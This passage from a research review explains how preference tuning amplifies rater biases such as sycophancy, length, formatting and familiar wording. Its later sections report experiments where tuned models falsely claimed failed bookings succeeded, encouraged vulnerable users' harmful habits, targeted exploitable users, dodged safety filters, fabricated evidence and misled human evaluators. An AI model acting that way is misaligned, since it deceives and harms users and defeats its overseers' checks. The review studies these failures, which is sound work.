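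The theory also takes the raters' preferences as given. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people don't always have a stable preference, so some labels express one formed on the spot or none at all. Such choices may depend on the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions, and if they do so consistently, the reward model will learn this pattern too.

The proof also simplifies by treating each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to agree with users about bread may make it more agreeable about medicine, even if raters preferred corrections there. Learning to correct users on one topic can also make the model less likely to agree with their mistakes on another.

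The formula describes a single round of tuning from a fixed base policy, but companies that train on user feedback update their models repeatedly. If each round penalises distance only from the previous version, the multipliers compound. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$, with the same 60% preference each time, raise agreement from 30% to 96%, as one round at $\beta = 10$ would. No single round adds more than about 10 percentage points. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, ten rounds take just over two days.

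## Rater biases that have been shown to grow

In theory, tuning can turn a 60% preference among raters into a habit that appears in 96% of responses. To show that this has happened with a real bias, researchers must establish that raters favour a feature even when it does not improve a response, that the reward model gives responses with the feature higher scores, and that the tuned policy produces it more often than the base policy. Few studies test all three with the same raters and models, so the evidence for most biases comes from several experiments that are not fully comparable.

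A serious objection to calling these preferences biases is that raters who choose longer, tidier or warmer responses may simply be recognising good ones. An answer that tells a baker how long to let the dough rise and at what temperature is longer than one that leaves this out, and it is better. Numbered steps help people follow a recipe, and a beginner whose loaf has failed may learn more from a kind answer than from a curt one.

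Researchers try to answer this objection by comparing responses of equal quality. They can edit a response so that only one feature changes, or they can score many features of each pair and estimate statistically how much each contributes to the preference. Editing works well for bold type. It works less well for length, because cutting words usually cuts content, and it hardly works for agreement, because a response that stops agreeing with a false claim also becomes more accurate. Statistical estimates can cover any feature, but they control only for qualities that someone has scored.

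### Agreement with the user

The first systematic search for this bias in preference data came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

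$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The equation includes all the features, so $\alpha_i$ estimates the effect of feature $i$ with the others held constant.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although truthfulness helped too. Optimisation can turn even a 6-point preference into a strong tendency in the model's responses.

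GPT-4 scored both truthfulness and agreement, and a convincing falsehood can fool an AI grader as well as a crowdworker. The regression also did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, they found a lean towards agreement of about 14 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right. Among Chatbot Arena's visitors, the lean rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

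Even reasonable choices by raters can produce a biased reward model. If most users' claims in a dataset are true, raters will usually be right to prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on those choices may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model and crowdworkers would favor responses that endorse false claims. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction also explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also tended to choose the explained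 correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up.

The responses in these comparisons differed in quality. For each endorsement, the team generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, while a person wrote the brief corrections. The results are therefore better evidence of how raters and reward models would handle a skilled flatterer than of how much they like agreement for its own sake. Shapira and colleagues' test of three public reward models has a similar weakness.

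Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model for best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, the chosen responses agreed less often with a wrong answer the user had suggested and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes about poems and feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of a text both became more common. The starting models and prompts differed, which may explain the contrasting results.

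For the hardest misconceptions, the team had a model generate 4,096 deliberately sycophantic responses, some of which corrected the error anyway. A judge that always preferred the truth selected a correction for about three quarters of the misconceptions, while the Claude 2 reward model did so for only about a quarter. For about half of the misconceptions, then, a correction was available but the reward model did not select it.

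More recent work has isolated the effect of the reward on training, but with AI judges instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under grading instructions that emphasised these values, and again under instructions that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised the values. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A reward that favours agreement can therefore increase inappropriate agreement, though the effect here was small.

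### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences, and the responses became much longer in each case. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length alone, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

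| Task and source of labels | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions; annotators | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions; votes by website users | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation; automatically generated labels | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

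The win rates compare each model with the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by AI models. For the last column, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The formula worked about as well as the ordinary reward, which suggests that the reward models had learned little of value beyond length.

The last column can also be read as supporting the objection that longer answers can be better. On the long-answer task, the model trained on the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model with the ordinary reward, yet won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight untuned responses gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of 48%, so the judges were not rewarding length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its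 answers by describing more. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on the conversation task fell from 64% to 51%.

In all three datasets, raters chose the longer response only a little more than half the time. The reward model's scores tracked length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.72 on the long-answer task, so the bias had already grown before reinforcement learning began. Balancing that dataset so that long and short responses won equally often removed the correlation, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had relied on length because length was easy to detect and it had found little else that predicted the labels.

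Chatbot Arena vote counts also show a preference for longer responses, but they don't show whether people would still choose the longer of two equally good ones. Recent results from user feedback suggest they often would not. Meta's training on heart reactions left the average length almost unchanged, and the reward model built from WildChat users' replies was good at rejecting attractive but wrong answers. An annotator paid to compare two answers may take length as a sign of effort, while a user has to read the whole answer to get something done.

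### Bold type, lists and exclamation marks

Formatting is easier to isolate. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses with a given feature and made copies that differed only in lacking it. GPT-4 and six open models judged 200 such pairs per feature. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 76% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model chose bold type 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%, but emojis only 15%.

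High win rates show that the preference is consistent, but they don't measure its strength. If a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of any response with bold type, the bold version will win every matched pair. Training at $\beta = 5$ would then increase the odds of bold type by only 5%. We need the size of the reward gap as well as its sign to predict what tuning will do.

The evidence about human raters, who did not judge the matched pairs, comes from nearly 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning responses and 15.8% of losing ones. Voters also favoured bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. The two responses in a pair usually came from different models, and a better model may also format its answers more, so voters may have been choosing the better answer rather than the formatting.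 Even a matched pair would not prove that a preference for bold type is a mistake, since bold type can help a reader find the important part.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then planted a bias in training data to see how much it would affect a reward model. They first trained the model on 71,600 comparisons, having removed every response with bold type or lists. It chose the version with a list in 51% of matched pairs. After they added about 100 comparisons in which the response with a list won, it chose the list 71.5% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons favouring bold type raised the win rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. So few examples were enough because the rest of the data contained no comparisons in which a response with bold type lost.

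The bias then spread to the policy. DPO made an instruction-tuned Llama model use more bold type and lists with all four reward models tested, including the one trained on data without either. Methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training increased both features further. One of these, iterative DPO, reached the same level after its first round of 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and exceeded it in later rounds. The team reset the starting point for the KL penalty at each round, so this is the compounding that the theory predicts when a company tunes a model repeatedly.

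This experiment is one of the few that trace a bias from the labels to the finished model. But the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, and GPT-4 supplied the other labels, so the experiment did not measure how much formatting human raters' labels would have produced.

### Confidence

Overconfidence is harder to study because a single response rarely reveals it. A model is overconfident if, across many answers, it is wrong more often than its wording implies. A rater comparing two responses to one question cannot see this. If a firm answer such as "The dough needs four hours" is right, the rater is justified in preferring it to a hedged one.

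Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong and states half of its answers without hedging, and that raters who cannot check the facts choose the unhedged version of an answer 60% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, the tuned model would state 88% of its answers without hedging. Because the raters could not tell which answers were wrong, the increase would apply to wrong answers too, and the share of questions that get an unhedged wrong answer would rise from 10% to nearly 18%. The model's accuracy would not change, but its wording would be a poorer guide to when it is wrong.

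The evidence that this happens in practice is incomplete. *From Lists to Emojis* found that human voters slightly favour responses with an affirmative tone. GPT-4 chose the affirmative version in 89% of matched pairs, but five of the six open models chose it in only 21% to 60%. An affirmative tone is also different from certainty, since a response can begin enthusiastically and then express uncertainty.

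*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that finished language models are reluctant to express uncertainty. This reluctance could come from raters or from instruction-tuning examples, which mostly show an assistant that knows the answer. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to have people rate the same answers with and without an honest expression of doubt, and measure how well the confidence the model expresses matches its accuracy before and after preference tuning.

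Sharma and colleagues found that assistants abandoned correct answers under mild pressure ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") even after stating high confidence in them. Tuning might therefore make a model both more confident in its first answer and quicker to give it up, and a test of only one of these effects would miss the other.

### Familiar wording

A chatbot asked for several jokes on one topic may tell the same one repeatedly, a loss of variety called mode collapse. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer text that sounds familiar. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what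 is easy to read.

They use the base policy's own probability as a measure of how familiar a response sounds, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (The paper also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

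$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

The paper writes the exponent as $1 + \alpha/\beta$ because its $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here. If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and tuning raises their base probabilities to a power. Suppose the base policy produces four equally funny jokes about bread 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With an exponent of 2, it produces the most common one 53% of the time and the rarest 3%. With an exponent of 5, it produces them 79% and less than 0.1% of the time. This can happen even if no rater thinks the common joke is funnier, as long as raters find it slightly more familiar.

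To estimate $\alpha$, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate the correctness and helpfulness of each response separately. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

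These estimates can't go directly into the exponent, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole response, which gives an exponent of about 1.06 at $\beta = 10$. Even an exponent this close to 1 can matter, because whole responses differ enormously in probability.

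A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher rating, so it was rated higher about 59% of the time. At the lower figure, tuning would multiply that response's advantage by $1.42^{\beta}$, which is nearly 6 at $\beta = 5$.

Even when two responses are equally correct, raters may have good reason to prefer the more typical one. Text to which a language model assigns low probability may be original, but it may also be clumsy or hard to follow, which would justify a lower helpfulness rating. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in 54 to 62% of pairs, but that comparison did not control for quality, and the labels in one of the datasets came from GPT-4.

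The team also measured how variety changed during training. At each stage, they had the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 write many continuations of the same poems, and scored how much these differed in meaning. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. Preference tuning nearly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss occurred during instruction tuning. The experiment does not show that typicality bias caused the later fall because, as Xiao and colleagues argued, optimisation can reduce variety even if raters have no preference for familiar text.

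Other models have shown different patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, the answers to 40 to 79% of the questions in one test all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Specific training data can explain some repetition without a general bias. Hamilton and Mimno, whom *Character-Name Concentration* also cites, traced one stock story pattern, with the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

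Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that much of the variety remains after tuning. In their method, verbalized sampling, the model is prompted for five responses and the probability of each, instead of a single response. With it, the fully tuned Tülu model's poems scored around 30% for variety, about two thirds of the pretrained model's score. Human judges confirmed the improvement with other models. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. But asking for a plain list of jokes did almost as well, at 2.93. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Mode collapse is therefore partly a change in what the model gives first, and a test that repeats one simple request will overstate how much variety the model has lost.

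### Dialect, gender and country

For biases about groups of people, the best evidence concerns reward models and finished policies. What the raters themselves preferred is largely unknown.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The texts in each pair have the same content, so they are better matched than a long and a short answer. Because machine translation can make a text sound unnatural, the study also used texts written by people. The reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on texts in African American Language, and often scored them lower than the mainstream versions.

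The loss of accuracy and the lower scores can have different causes. Accuracy here means agreement with human judgments, and limited training data in the dialect could have reduced it. The lower scores could have the same cause, or they could come from annotators who marked the dialect down. A reward model that reproduced those annotators' prejudice would be accurate on their labels but still biased.

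*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) measured bias against transgender and nonbinary people at different stages of training in 16 Llama and Pythia models. It used 90,000 prompts in which a named person discloses a gender identity, and measured how often the models continued with language that did not respect that identity. Most models that went through instruction tuning and then DPO were more biased than their pretrained versions, but DPO applied directly to the pretrained model typically reduced the bias. The effect of preference tuning on a bias therefore depends on the model it starts from and cannot be predicted from the preference data alone.

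Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that tuning created disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions, but improved performance in several languages. A gap between dialects can widen even when speakers of both benefit. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in one dialect and from 55% to 65% in another, the gap triples. With opinions, a gain for one country can more easily be a loss for another, because a model that moves closer to one country's typical answer to a survey question may move away from another's.

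Rater bias in the usual sense may contribute little to such gaps. If most annotators come from one country, the model will learn that country's standards even if each annotator judges honestly and well by them. Recruiting annotators from elsewhere might help, but asking the same annotators to work more carefully would not.

### Habits that came before the raters

If a study compares only a pretrained model with the finished product, its estimate of the raters' effect will include the effects of every other training stage in between. Yang and colleagues, who found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, also tested the pretrained versions of their three models. These abandoned correct answers under pressure 59 to 78% of the time, compared with 51 to 61% after instruction tuning. Pretrained models imitate text of all kinds, in which people often back down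 when challenged. Some responses from the three pretrained models were malformed, which makes their rates less reliable.

By contrast, flattery of the user's self-image increased mostly during instruction tuning. The pretrained models scored between 41% and 53%, and instruction tuning raised their scores to between 75% and 84%. Preference tuning then changed them by no more than 4 points in either direction. Without the measurement between the two stages, the increase would have looked like a clear case of amplification by raters.

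A model's habits can also grow stronger after preference tuning. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 81.8% of the time after DPO and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the reward was supposed to depend on correct answers. This was the largest increase at any stage of its training.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. For each model, they identified a direction in its internal activations that distinguishes answers agreeing with the user's opinion from answers that disagree. Pushing the activations along this direction made two of the models much more sycophantic but barely affected OLMo 3. The team also measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. Instruction-tuning and preference data had similar averages, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples as preference examples,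 and the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were all for instruction tuning.

The team concludes that models are exposed to more sycophancy during instruction tuning than during preference tuning, but counting examples understates the effect preference data can have. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate a whole response, most of which has nothing to do with agreement, while preference tuning trains directly on the differences between two responses. In all three model families, the chosen response was on average more sycophantic than the rejected one. The preference data therefore favoured sycophancy, even though tuning on it often didn't make the models more sycophantic.

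The table shows how far the evidence for each bias extends.

| Bias | Do raters favour it at equal quality? | Does the reward model? | Does it grow in preference tuning? | Main missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Slightly, but it varies between datasets | Sometimes, even when the user is wrong | In some models and tests; it falls in others | A rise traced to particular human raters |
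| Length | Slight lean, with quality not matched | Yes, strongly | Yes | Human choices between equally good long and short answers |
| Bold type and lists | They favour it, with quality not matched | Yes, on matched pairs | Yes, most with online training | Human judgments of the matched pairs |
| Confidence | They slightly favour an affirmative tone | Mixed results for tone | Not established | Ratings of the same answer with and without doubt |
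| Familiar wording | Yes, when correctness is equal | Inferred from ratings | Yes, but much of the loss can come earlier | Proof that raters' taste caused the loss of variety |
| Mainstream English over African American Language | Not established | Often | Not established | Raters' own preferences, and a comparison of training stages |
| Bias against transgender and nonbinary people | Not established | DPO has no separate reward model | Depends on the starting model | Raters' own preferences |
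| Some countries and English dialects over others | Not established | Not established | Yes, gaps appear after tuning | Whether raters, earlier data or both are responsible |

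## When the model learns to influence its raters

Training can improve ratings by matching tastes that raters already have, such as a liking for bold type or agreement. But a response can also earn a better rating by changing what the rater believes. Suppose an assistant tries to book a restaurant table and the booking system fails. Reporting the failure would annoy the user, whereas claiming that the table is booked would please the user, who would rate the conversation before discovering at the restaurant that the claim was false. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for winning good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater.

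A model can learn to deceive its raters without anyone intending it. Suppose the base policy falsely confirms 5% of failed bookings, and that 80% of the ratings for false confirmations are thumbs-up, compared with 20% for honest reports. A reward model that predicts these ratings will score false confirmations higher by ln 16, or about 2.8. Tuning would then raise their share from 5% to 46% at β = 1 and to 93% at β = 2. Users dislike being lied to and would rate false confirmations down if they could see the error, so asking them about their preferences would not reveal the problem.

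### Training on simulated thumbs

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether a safety-trained model would learn to influence its raters. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had other language models play the users and rate each response from 1 to 10. From each batch of 160 conversations, they counted the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, ran the new version with new simulated users, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

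| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user with a problem such as addiction wants permission to give in | Supporting the desire | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
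| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to try it, because simulated users who did so enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved this way, apart from some bad advice and a habit of agreeing with users about politics. Harmful responses appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The tuned model praised the plan and suggested how to hide it.

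In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly gave users what they had already said they wanted. In the booking and advice settings, it went further and gained reward by changing what users believed or did.

### Singling out the users it can influence

In these first experiments, every user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

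Such a small group is enough because the formula for the best policy sets the probabilities separately for each prompt, using only the rewards for that prompt. If the prompt reveals that the user is exploitable, the best policy responds the same way whether such users are 2% of the population or all of it. Selecting conversations with extreme ratings can also give these users extra weight. Two percent of 160 conversations is about three, and if those three rank among the top ten, they supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

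The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, the profiles suggested that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the mention of gullibility made it more cautious.

But the cue has to be reliable. Suppose a harmful response gains one point with an exploitable user and loses one with anyone else. If 2% of users are exploitable, harmful responses raise the model's average score only if it gives them more than 49 times as often to exploitable users as to others. When Williams and colleagues removed every difference between the users' profiles and opening messages, the model had to infer from the conversation which users were exploitable. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others, which is less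 than four times as often. This raised its average score because the two groups were the same size. If only 2% of users were exploitable, the model would have to become far more selective or stop giving harmful responses.

This kind of targeting is a particular risk of user feedback. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With user feedback, the user's messages and any stored memory of past conversations give the model information about the person who will rate the response.

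When the researchers let the trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even if that required misreading the user's situation. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these justifications can't establish whether the model was manipulating people deliberately.

### Safeguards that hid the problem

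Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the mix, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried a simple question about harm, a written list of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

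In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This also hid the error, and the filter often missed it. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. But a question about the weather is harmless in most conversations, and a user might find it helpful.

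Standard benchmarks detected almost none of this behaviour. The team used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer to match the user's suggestion and whether it gives kinder feedback on work the user likes. A third test measured toxic language in completed sentences. Scores often stayed the same even when all the users in training were exploitable. When only 2% were exploitable, the remaining differences disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, which could give a developer false confidence.

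The benchmarks did not include the situations where the model had learned to misbehave, such as a failed booking or a vulnerable person seeking permission. However, the behaviour could spread beyond the training tasks, as a model trained only on the advice setting also learned to lie about bookings.

### What later experiments add

The same harmful behaviours appeared when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested the effect of model size more systematically. They trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half of the simulated users were exploitable. They used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score better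 than the others.

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the other two settings, advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72). To find out why, the team changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those for therapy only after the team also stated the users' vulnerability outright and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed it. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously when a user's vulnerability is stated, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs of it.

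Safety training accounted for much of the restraint in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Early restraint did not always last. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, so a developer who stopped testing then would have judged it safe, but it went on to exploit users more than the smaller Qwen models did.

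The eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is stronger evidence about the effect of the setting than about current systems. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Qwen3 models and rewarded influence directly. The model played a prosecutor who had a fixed list of evidence from a historical London trial and three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

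With a juror who began at 10%, the model invented about one piece of evidence per case at first and more than six after 100 training steps. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind, but the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. The model also invented more in two settings it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

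Some of these inventions may have been errors rather than lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the model whether its own invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the false ones. Improving the model's ability to spot fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable methods with penalties for dishonest ones produced the best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness.

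### Tests with real evaluators

The best-known evidence from real people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to solve programming problems. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they based the reward on whether the code passed two simple tests, to imitate how people had checked code in a pilot study.

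People then judged responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
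| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The responses were barely more accurate after training. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. They put no less effort into judging it; readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained one. The trained model's arguments were less often self-contradictory, and they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

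Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later challenged these results in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll also co-led the study of simulated thumbs ratings by Williams and colleagues. The three found that the original code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

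The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model, used step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they cut the story as in the original but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy.

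The cuts therefore explain why the original model could not learn to answer, but they do not fully explain why it learned to mislead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering experiment, or the programming experiment, in which the code cut short about a third of the problems. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges cannot read a long source for every answer.

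The measurements of human error are still valid. They show that a model can become better at fooling people when the reward model lacks the information needed to check the facts, as many users do. They are weak evidence that this happens when the reward model has that information. Williams and colleagues cited Wen's results as evidence from real people that supported their own simulations, and that support is now weaker.

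### Biases that enter through the model's own responses

A model can also affect its raters' choices without deceiving anyone, because it usually writes the responses they compare. Suppose 20% of a model's baking answers mention a particular brand of flour, and these happen to be its better answers, so raters prefer them 75% of the time. No rater cares about the brand, but the labels do not record why raters chose an answer. At β = 5, tuning would raise the share of answers that mention the brand from 20% to 98%.

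Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model with this kind of link between quality and an irrelevant feature. When a prompt contained the common phrase "can you", the model gave a good answer containing the word "AI" about half the time and a poorer answer without the word the rest of the time. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair.

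In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected response did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%. The judge, GPT-4.1, did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. Training with either reinforcement learning or DPO raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

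The team used best-of-N selection to test nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation, and all nine became more common. The keyword also spread when the team selected responses with outside reward models that preferred answers without it. The covariance formula predicts this, because the responses with the keyword were better in other ways and so scored higher. When the team made responses with and without the keyword equally good, the keyword did not spread.

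The biased data could affect other models too. Hahm and colleagues used it to train reward models for two models that had no built-in link between the keyword and quality. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons eventually slowed the spread of the keyword but also slowed the improvement in quality.

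"Tampering" doesn't require the model to have a plan, although the word suggests one. The researchers deliberately created the link in these experiments, which don't show whether such links arise in ordinary training. Milder ones probably do, since agreeing with a user is often appropriate and raters then reward it for good reasons.

### Users who vote strategically

Raters can also influence the model. Some users already praise harmful answers to get more of them, as the LMSYS conversations showed. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could change a model for everyone else. They simulated such feedback, mixed it with ordinary preference data and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the mixture.

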